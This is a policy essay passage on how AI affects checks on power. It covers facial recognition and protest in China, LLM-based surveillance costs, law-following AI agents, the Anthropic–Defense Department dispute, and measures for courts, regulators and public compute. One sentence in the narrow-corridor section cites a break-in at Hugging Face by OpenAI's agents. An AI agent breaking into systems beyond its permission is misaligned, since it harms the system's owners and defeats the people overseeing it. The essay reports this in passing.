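The best evidence on AI and protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China that compared prefectures, the administrative level below a province. The researchers took 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, demands and threats, from a database built on news reports. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 between facial-recognition companies and police or other security bodies. One, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, required a system that covered at least 30 million people.

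After unrest, prefectures bought more facial recognition, mostly in the next quarter. Their purchases had risen only slightly just before the unrest, so their buying probably wasn't already speeding up. They also bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the images for facial recognition.

An economic slump might have caused both the protests and the police purchases. To rule this out, Beraja and colleagues used local weather, which can make protests more likely but shouldn't otherwise affect what the police buy. The results were similar when they counted only the unrest that the weather predicted.

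It was harder to find out whether the technology worked. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might suggest that cameras cause protests. Beraja and colleagues again used the weather, and found that weather favouring unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures whose security bodies had accumulated more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that weather favouring protest raises the number of incidents in a quarter from 2.0 to 3.0 in a prefecture with little facial recognition, but only from 2.0 to 2.4 in a prefecture with a lot of it. The technology would then have prevented 60% of the extra unrest.

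The count of incidents comes from news reports, which is a weakness in a country with state-controlled media because police who are better at preventing protests may also be better at keeping them out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that a count based on Radio Free Asia showed very similar levels. They don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

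One study found that security agencies that had bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police, and more of their staff worked in skilled desk jobs. The study doesn't show whether any officer had refused an order, but it shows a government replacing some of the people who could have refused. An officer who sees a name on a list at a desk may also find it easier to comply than one who faces the crowd.

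The contracts also helped the companies that won them. A company produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses, within two years of its first contract from a security agency in a prefecture with above-average unrest. It also became three times as likely to start exporting, so a crackdown in one city can help pay for technology that other governments buy.

Suppressing protests may have a downside for China's leaders. Some scholars think reports of local unrest help the central government find out which local officials are failing. If so, technology that keeps people from protesting also protects failing local officials from their superiors.

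These purchases predate ChatGPT. Facial recognition identifies people, but language models can also process what they say. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 to watch about 16 million people. If each resident spoke 16,000 words a day and the state already had transcripts, a model at Phi 4's price could process a day of the country's conversations for about $41,000.

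Someone would still have to act on the results. If the model flagged one resident in a thousand each day, officers would have 16,000 people to investigate. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, expect AI agents to take over part of this work too, because an agent can search several surveillance feeds and then act against the people it finds.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

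AI agents normally carry out instructions, though Lazar and Cuéllar note that developers could in principle give them grounds for refusing. In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose designing agents that refuse to break important laws even when their user tells them to. They call an agent that would break the law out of loyalty to its user an "AI henchman", and they consider the problem most urgent where agents exercise government power.

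AI agents trained to refuse illegal orders could be a stronger check than human conscience. If each of 10,000 soldiers has a 10% chance of refusing an illegal order, about 9,000 will obey. But 10,000 copies of one AI model will probably all make the same choice. They will all refuse if the developer trained the model well, but all obey if someone has found a way around the training.

An agent may also not know that an order is illegal. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI systems will tend to have less context than people and be easier to fool. A soldier who hears that a court has approved an operation can check the news or ask people he knows, but an agent on a closed military network may see only what its operator shows it. In a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts disagree about what the law is, even a well-informed agent would have to choose a side, and its developer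 would have to decide in advance which one.

The law itself may also be the problem. Lazar and Cuéllar describe "autocratic legalism", in which elected leaders such as Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela use legal means to take control of the courts and other institutions that restrain them. A human judge or civil servant might resist a lawful order that furthers such a takeover, while an agent that only follows the law would carry it out. Law-following AI would therefore protect people better against a sudden illegal coup than against a government that changes the law first.

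### Anthropic and the Defense Department

An AI company can also use a contract to limit what a government does with its models. Anthropic's terms barred the US Defense Department from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026, the department demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might help an enemy sabotage American systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

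Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, which she thought looked like retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

The dispute was partly about how much surveillance is already legal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could use such records to piece together the lives of millions of people, so a model that obeyed every law could still help to watch the whole population. Anthropic's contract gave people more protection from this than the law did.

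The department believed that the law, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. This is a serious objection, because nobody elected Anthropic, and a company able to veto surveillance could also veto a defence operation that most voters support. But a supplier that declines a contract withholds only its own work, as an official who resigns does, and the government is still free to find another supplier.

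The freedom to refuse is a weak check when the government can find someone else who will agree. Two officials refused Nixon's order to fire the Watergate prosecutor, but the third carried it out. The Defense Department had another AI supplier the same day. If every American company had refused, the department could have run an open-weight model a few months behind the best on its own computers. The main drawbacks would have been delay and bad publicity. A supplier may also be unable to see whether the government is following its terms on a classified network.

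Hadshar warns that efforts to prevent one group from seizing power can help another seize it. For example, closer government oversight of AI companies might stop a chief executive from building secret loyalties into military systems, but could also make it easier for officials to get the models they want.

### Legislatures, inspectors and courts

Legislatures and inspectors can use AI to watch the executive. A committee could have a model compare an agency's spending with what the law allowed, much as Digital Democracy lets reporters search votes in California. The Treasury's inspector general could review thousands of case files instead of a sample. But a president can dismiss an inspector whose findings the president dislikes. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. A judge later found that he had broken the law, but she didn't reinstate them.

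Courts depend on officials even more directly. A judge who orders a prisoner's release relies on a jailer to unlock the door. In the United States, the marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. Davidson and colleagues imagine a popular president who puts AI throughout the executive branch and tells it to give priority to presidential directives, with only minimal legal checks. If such a system ran the jails, a judge's release order would have no effect if the president opposed it, however good the court's own AI was. Replacing officials with such a system would therefore weaken the courts too.

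The same software could strengthen the courts if it gave their orders priority. If a system released a prisoner as soon as a judge ordered it, officials could not hold up the release by losing the paperwork. Lazar and Cuéllar likewise think a more effective bureaucracy could serve democracy, and could help detect officials who favour themselves or their friends. Whether automation helps or harms the courts would depend on whose instructions the system follows first and who can change that setting.

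### Citizens' tools and app stores

Lazar and Cuéllar want citizens to have their own AI agents, which could shield them from surveillance, advise them when someone uses a lawsuit to silence them, and help them organise. They are hopeful because many companies make capable models and prices are falling. However, citizens usually get their software through a few companies, which a government can pressure.

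ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people report sightings of US immigration agents and warned users nearby. It didn't need AI. In October 2025, the Justice Department asked Apple to remove the app from its App Store, saying it put agents in danger, and Apple did. There was no Android version. The app's developer, Joshua Aaron, later sued the government, arguing that it had violated his freedom of speech.

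An AI agent that did the same job would depend on more companies than ICEBlock did. It would need an app store and probably also a rented model and a cloud provider, any of which could cut it off. A developer could reduce this dependence by running a small open-weight model on the user's phone and publishing the tool as a website. But fewer people would find it there, and a tool that warns people about something nearby is only useful if many of them report what they see.

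AI also can't replace protests. Lazar and Cuéllar argue that taking part in politics lets people show, through effort or personal risk, how many of them support a cause. Soldiers facing a crowd in a square can see that support, and may recognise their neighbours. People can send a million emails through AI agents with almost no effort or risk, so an officer deciding whether to obey orders would learn little from them.

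### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson give a reason to be cautious about keeping AI out of government to prevent an overpowerful state. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), they argue that people are free only where a strong state faces a society strong enough to restrain it. If the state becomes too strong, the result is what they call a Despotic Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. If it is too weak, the result is an Absent Leviathan, and people are at the mercy of warlords or rigid local customs. To stay in the corridor between the two, state and society both have to keep gaining strength. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

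Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier apply this to AI in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). Surveillance and automated administration could push a country towards despotism. But if AI strengthens companies, criminals and other private groups faster than the state, people may stop expecting the state to protect them. The floods of AI-written complaints and records requests are a mild example of AI weakening public offices, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a more serious one.

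Some protections against despotism can also make a government less capable. A government that bans AI in its tax office keeps thousands of human officials who could refuse an illegal order, but it may lose its ability to tax companies that use AI. It could instead choose which work to automate based on how much damage an abuse would do. Software that checks sums on a tax return gives a ruler little new power compared with software that decides whom the police arrest.

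Bullock, Hammond and Krier want people to keep meaningful oversight of the decisions that AI helps to make. That takes enough staff, as well as a rule that a human must approve each decision. An official who has to approve or refuse 500 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, so she would rarely have time to work out which to refuse.

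## Measures that would strengthen the checks

An official who has to rule on 500 recommendations a day needs more colleagues, better tools or fewer recommendations. The same is true of judges, tax inspectors and ombudsmen with their own caseloads. In the formulas near the start, a government can meet these needs by raising a check's resources, raising its AI multiplier or reducing the work that others create for it. It can also change the penalty, the burden of proof or the size of the companies, without changing how anyone uses AI.

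### Public computing power

Governments can buy computing power, or collect it from companies, and share it with people who couldn't otherwise afford it. The U.S. National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. The pilot has supported over 800 research projects with help from more than 25 private partners, according to NSF.

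The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is turning it into a permanent programme. The cost is $35 million over five years, according to a press release from the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026), which will run NAIRR's new operations centre. That is $7 million a year, roughly what Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together planned to invest every five minutes in 2026. NAIRR had no law of its own earlier in the year, when a group of senators reintroduced a bill to give it one, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. Without such a law, a later administration could close it more easily.

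The main objection to using NAIRR to check AI companies is that it depends on them. Its partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026), so a researcher who uses it to test OpenAI's models may be relying on help from OpenAI or its suppliers.

California planned a public alternative, CalCompute, in its 2025 AI safety law, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The state left CalCompute out of its budget in May 2026. An independent group then formed the planning consortium itself, with the responsible agency's approval, and expects to report by January 1, 2027, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). In November the agency recommended using CalCompute to test advanced AI systems and funding it with a surcharge on the fees developers pay independent verifiers. That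 would give testers computing power that no developer controls. But where verification is voluntary, the surcharge would also give developers a reason to buy less of it.

CaliforniaCompute, a site that campaigns for the scheme, lists the cost of similar ones: $400 million for New York's Empire AI, £300 million for a British programme and €7 billion for a European one between 2021 and 2027. Most checks, including courts and local newspapers, would gain little from such spending, because a model can already read 100,000 pages for a few dollars at the prices quoted earlier. The main exception is evaluators of frontier models, whose tests can use hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of tokens.

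### Public models

A government can also fund an AI model. In *Rewiring Democracy*, Schneier and Sanders advocate public AI, which public bodies or non-profits build and run for public benefit. In *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, Sanders told Big Think that such systems would give private companies a baseline to beat on cost, availability and transparency.

Two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released a free-to-use model called Apertus in September 2025, with federal funding. Schneier on Security's *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026) puts it a year or two behind the main corporate models but calls it more than adequate for the vast majority of uses. Current AI, an organisation founded at the 2025 Paris AI summit, is raising $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to proprietary AI and has built its first chatbot on Apertus, according to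 EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*.

A year or two is a long lag in a direct contest. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, the leader can handle tasks 8 to 64 times as long. The best open-weight models are only about four months behind and free to download. A tax office that wants to read confidential returns on its own computers would get more from an open-weight model. A public model is more useful to an agency that can't use Chinese models or needs to know what data the model was trained on.

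Governments also have a poor record with large technology projects, and companies may capture the bodies that run them. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) accepts this concern but cites GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope as public successes. It suggests restructuring governments' existing spending on AI purchases rather than taking funds from other priorities.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed instead that the public own part of the AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that companies would expect favourable policies in return, since the government would want to protect its investment. It argues that public AI and a tax on energy would be better. A regulator whose government owns shares in a company has a conflict of interest, somewhat like an auditor paid by the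 company.

### People who can use the tools

Agencies need engineers to adapt AI to their work and to understand the companies they regulate. The FTC created an Office of Technology for this purpose in 2023. Hiring 20 more engineers at $500,000 each, which is closer to what AI companies pay, would cost the FTC $10 million a year, or about 2.5% of its budget of roughly $400 million. If those engineers raised the share of casework that AI could do from 40% to 50%, and AI did that work at ten times human speed, the agency's output would rise by 16%, from 1.56 to 1.82 times what it would be without AI.

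No agency has measured such a gain, so the 10 points are a guess. The stronger objection is that governments can quickly undo the hiring, as the IRS's loss of 63 AI staff showed. Engineers may also leave to work for the companies they used to investigate, though higher pay would make that less tempting.

Consumers could pool their resources too. Edelman and colleagues describe AI intermediaries that would negotiate for thousands of consumers at once and pay each supplier according to how much it had benefited them. A large group could afford as good an agent as a retailer's. But someone would have to measure the benefit, and suppliers would try to influence the measurement.

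### Reports that software can read

Companies already know what is in their records, so requiring them to report those records in a standard format helps the people who check on them more than it helps the companies. The IRS estimates that Americans misreport about 1% of their wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, and about 55% of income that nobody else reports to the agency. A reporting duty would create records of that income.

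São Paulo recruited customers to do some of this reporting. The state gave shoppers tax rebates and lottery tickets if they asked for a receipt with their taxpayer number on it, and they could check online whether the shop had declared the sale. The economist Joana Naritomi found that this raised retailers' reported revenue by at least 21% over four years. The state had to pay for the rebates, and the scheme worked without modern AI.

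Such reporting duties are hard to pass. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed that American banks report the yearly totals flowing in and out of most accounts. Banks objected to the cost and the intrusion on customers' privacy, and Congress dropped the idea. Unless it exempts small firms, a reporting duty also burdens them most, because they have no compliance department. But an exemption gives large firms a reason to split their business among small ones.

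Outsiders can use records too if the law gives them access. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers demand data from the largest online platforms to study risks such as the spread of illegal content. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A right of access therefore needs someone who can punish a refusal. Giving researchers access also creates a privacy risk, as when an academic's app on Facebook collected the data behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

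Faster purchasing would help agencies use these records. American agencies could buy ChatGPT or Claude for $1 for a year under deals announced in August 2025, and California negotiated half-price access to Claude in 2026. Low prices help offices adopt a tool quickly, but they can tie an office to one supplier. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, agencies that relied on Claude had to replace it. A contract for a given level of ability would avoid this problem by letting the agency switch models, and would capture most of the fall in prices. But agencies that buy faster may test less, and the IRS already runs case-selection tools without records of testing their data.

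### Sorting cases without deciding them

AI can speed up courts by sorting cases. The higher regional court in Stuttgart faced thousands of appeals from car owners who said manufacturers had cheated on diesel emissions. It used a program called OLGA, built with IBM, to extract details such as the engine type from the files and group similar cases, which judges then decided. IBM says this cut the time spent on each case by more than half, but IBM supplied the program, and emissions cases resemble each other much more than most lawsuits do.

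When a court uses software to rank complaints, a judge may never properly read the ones ranked low. Regularly reading a random sample of those would let the court publish its error rate and correct the program. Suppose the program puts 700 of 1,000 complaints at the back of the queue. If a clerk reads 100 of those 700 at random and finds three good claims, the program has probably misplaced about 21, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 5 to 60. Reading the samples would take up some of the time the software saved.

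A safer rule is to let software advance or approve a complaint, but never reject it. A bank ombudsman's program could uphold a complaint about a duplicate charge that appears in the bank's records, and a person would read everything else. Companies would object that all the program's mistakes would favour the customer, so they would need a quick way to appeal.

Schneier and Sanders would set deadlines for agencies rather than require them to use AI. In the Big Think interview, Sanders proposed making government answer routine benefit claims faster and letting each agency choose between more staff and better software. Americans die waiting for disability payments, tens of thousands a year by his estimate. But an agency can meet a deadline by denying claims, just as some agencies shrink their records backlogs by closing requests. The law would need to automatically approve any claim not answered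 by the deadline, at least until someone reviewed it.

### Cutting the flood without shutting people out

Charging a fee is the simplest way to discourage weak claims, but it can deter good ones too, as Britain's experience shows. In 2013 the government began charging workers up to £1,200 to bring a case to an employment tribunal. Claims fell by about two-thirds and stayed low. The share of claims that succeeded also fell, when it should have risen if the fees had mainly deterred weak claims. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled the fees unlawful because they denied people access to justice.

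Charges work better when they fall on professionals. Since 2025, the Financial Ombudsman Service has charged claims firms £250 per case, reduced to £75 if the customer wins. A firm that brings 1,000 cases a year pays about £250,000 if it loses them all and about £75,000 if it wins them all, so it has a reason to drop weak cases. The firm can still pass the cost on to customers who can't bring a case without help.

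Courts can apply the same principle to citations. A law firm that files an invented case should pay for the time it wasted, while a first-time litigant without a lawyer might get a warning and a chance to correct the filing. Courts could also run every filing through a program that checks whether the cited cases exist. This check would cost little and wouldn't require anyone to admit using AI. In 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans abandoned a proposed rule that would have made litigants certify whether they had used AI and checked its output.

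For public comments, the agency needs to know that a real person agreed to each message. An emailed link that the supposed sender must click would have exposed many of the false letters in California, though a fraudster can create email accounts. In 2024, Steven Adler and colleagues proposed a stronger method called personhood credentials. A trusted body checks a person once and issues a digital credential, which she can use to show each agency that she is a real person who hasn't already commented, without revealing her name. But people without identity documents may not get a credential, and issuers can exclude people.

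### When a larger fine is enough

The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that a government can raise fines almost for free, while catching more offenders costs money. In the invented example near the start, AI cut the agency's chance of winning to about 30%, so the 50 million fine no longer deterred a violation worth 20 million to the firm. A fine of 66 million would deter it again, provided the firm didn't spend more on its defence. To restore deterrence by winning more often, the agency would need a budget about 50% larger.

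The table shows what happens when the firm expects not to pay in full, or not to pay soon.

| What the firm expects | Fine needed | Agency budget needed if the fine stays at 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| To pay the whole fine at once | 66 million | 1.5 times today's |
| To pay after five years of appeals, earning 10% a year on the money meanwhile | 106 million | 4.1 times |
| A 40% chance that a new government drops the case | 110 million | 4.6 times |
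| Both the appeals and the 40% chance | 176 million | No budget is enough |
| To go bankrupt if the fine exceeds 40 million | No fine is enough | More than 2.3 times |

Raising fines is cheaper than improving detection as a way to deter large companies that can pay, even when they expect delay. But only a better chance of detection will deter a company with little to lose. Neither measure works if a company is certain that a new government will drop the case.

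Each of these problems also has its own remedy. A law that charges interest on unpaid fines, at the rate the firm earns on its money, removes the financial gain from appealing just to delay payment. If managers are personally liable, they can be penalised even if the company goes bankrupt, and private lawsuits can continue when a government loses interest in enforcement. According to California's Legislative Analyst's Office, a proposed state ballot initiative on frontier AI companies would allow private lawsuits, fines of up to 20% of a company's revenue in California, penalties for executives of up to $1 million per knowing violation, and prison for wilful violations.

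Larger penalties also do more damage when they are imposed by mistake. A firm that has done nothing wrong may settle to avoid a 30% risk of ruin. Research on ordinary crime, reviewed by the criminologist Daniel Nagin in 2013, suggests that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Companies with lawyers may weigh the risks more carefully than ordinary criminals do, but the formula probably overstates how much a rare, enormous fine deters them.

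### Who has to prove what

When neither side can prove its case, the side with the burden of proof loses. In the example given with the contest formula that allows for unresolved cases, the agency and the firm each won a third of the time, and the unresolved third went in the firm's favor. Shifting the burden of proof to the firm would give that third to the agency and double its success rate from 33% to 67%. If AI then tripled the work that both sides did, the agency's success rate would fall to 57%, because fewer cases would stay unresolved.

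The EU has adopted a partial version. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, covers software, including AI. If a company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

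This measure costs a government very little and helps most where the company holds all the records. The objection is that a careful company with poor records will pay for harm it didn't cause. Making claims easier to win would also bring more of them, including weak ones, and AI has already made claims easy to write. The EU requires a claimant to first show that her account is likely, which screens out some of the weak claims.

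### Independent pay and smaller companies

The best evidence on paying auditors independently comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to commission pollution audits and chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on an experiment with 473 plants. The researchers assigned auditors at random to about half of the plants, paid these auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less.

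The researchers changed everything together, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the pay. Someone also has to run the fund, and a government hostile to audits could cut its funding. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes a similar proposal for AI, with public institutes that test frontier models and laws that insulate them from the companies. It adds that the institutes would have to pay expert evaluators well. California's legislature has passed a later version of SB 813, which requires the state to certify organisations to test frontier models by January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Certification can exclude incompetent testers, but those who are certified may still depend on developers' fees.

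Antitrust action tries to shrink the company being checked. Suppose an agency with 1 million to spend has a 25% chance of winning against a firm with 3 million, and a court splits the firm into three equal parts. The agency then has a 50% chance against any one of them. But if all three break the rule and the agency divides its money among them, its chance in each case is 25% again. The three can also pool their lobbying, as internet providers did through Broadband for America. Breaking up a company therefore helps most when its parts compete and report on each other.

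Antitrust enforcement is slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020. A judge found in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly, and in September 2025 he ordered it to share some search data with rivals but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Sharing data could strengthen the checks more than a break-up would, if public-interest groups could get the data too.

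### Checks on a stronger regulator

Nearly all these measures give more power to a public body, which might abuse it. The legal scholar Philip Hamburger argues that American agencies already combine powers the Constitution meant to separate, since they write rules, enforce them and judge the cases. In 2024 the Supreme Court accepted part of this complaint when it ruled that the SEC must seek fines for fraud before a jury rather than its own judges. That protects defendants but makes each fine slower and more expensive to win.

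Data collected for one purpose can be used for another. In 2025 the IRS gave immigration authorities the addresses of about 47,000 people, and in November a judge blocked further sharing. Taxpayers who fear such sharing may stop filing, which would weaken the tax authority as a check. A reporting duty is safer if the law limits who may use the records and punishes anyone else who does.

Sanders told Big Think that layers of human bureaucracy had sheltered American democracy from authoritarian presidents, and that automating decisions creates "a central button or lever" for controlling policy. An agency that increases its capacity by replacing staff with AI is therefore easier for a bad leader to misuse, even though it is more effective under a good one.

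*The Digital Gorilla* proposes dividing the power, as James Madison did in the American constitution. Independent oversight bodies could demand evidence about AI systems and impose sanctions. Communities could refuse AI systems in their area, and humans would have to be able to override AI in high-stakes decisions. An AI system's authority would end on a fixed date unless lawmakers renewed it, as would the state's emergency uses of AI. The paper concedes that too much central control creates a single point of failure, while too much local control can set off a race to the lowest standards. It doesn't estimate the cost of these measures, and a company that had to win approval town by town might leave.

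Expiry dates also favour whoever benefits from delay. If a regulator's power to use AI lapses every three years unless lawmakers renew it, a company can end that power by blocking a renewal, while its own use of AI needs no renewal. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting the power continue while they debate, but that would remove much of the pressure to review it.

Edelman and colleagues worry more about how slowly regulators act than about what they might do. They suggest AI agents that would represent citizens in negotiations, for example by setting limits on an infrastructure project in real time. To learn what citizens value, the agents could use a "moral graph", which is built by asking people what they would pay attention to in a difficult situation, then whether someone who moved from one value to another would become wiser. When researchers used this process to ask a representative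 sample of Americans how a chatbot should answer sensitive questions, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

Agreeing on a chatbot's answer is much easier than agreeing on whose houses a road should replace. Edelman and colleagues also leave open how such agents could stay legitimate while acting too fast for people to supervise. A legislature could address the same problem by giving residents six months to object, however quickly the company's software completes the paperwork. The rule would also delay useful projects, including new homes.
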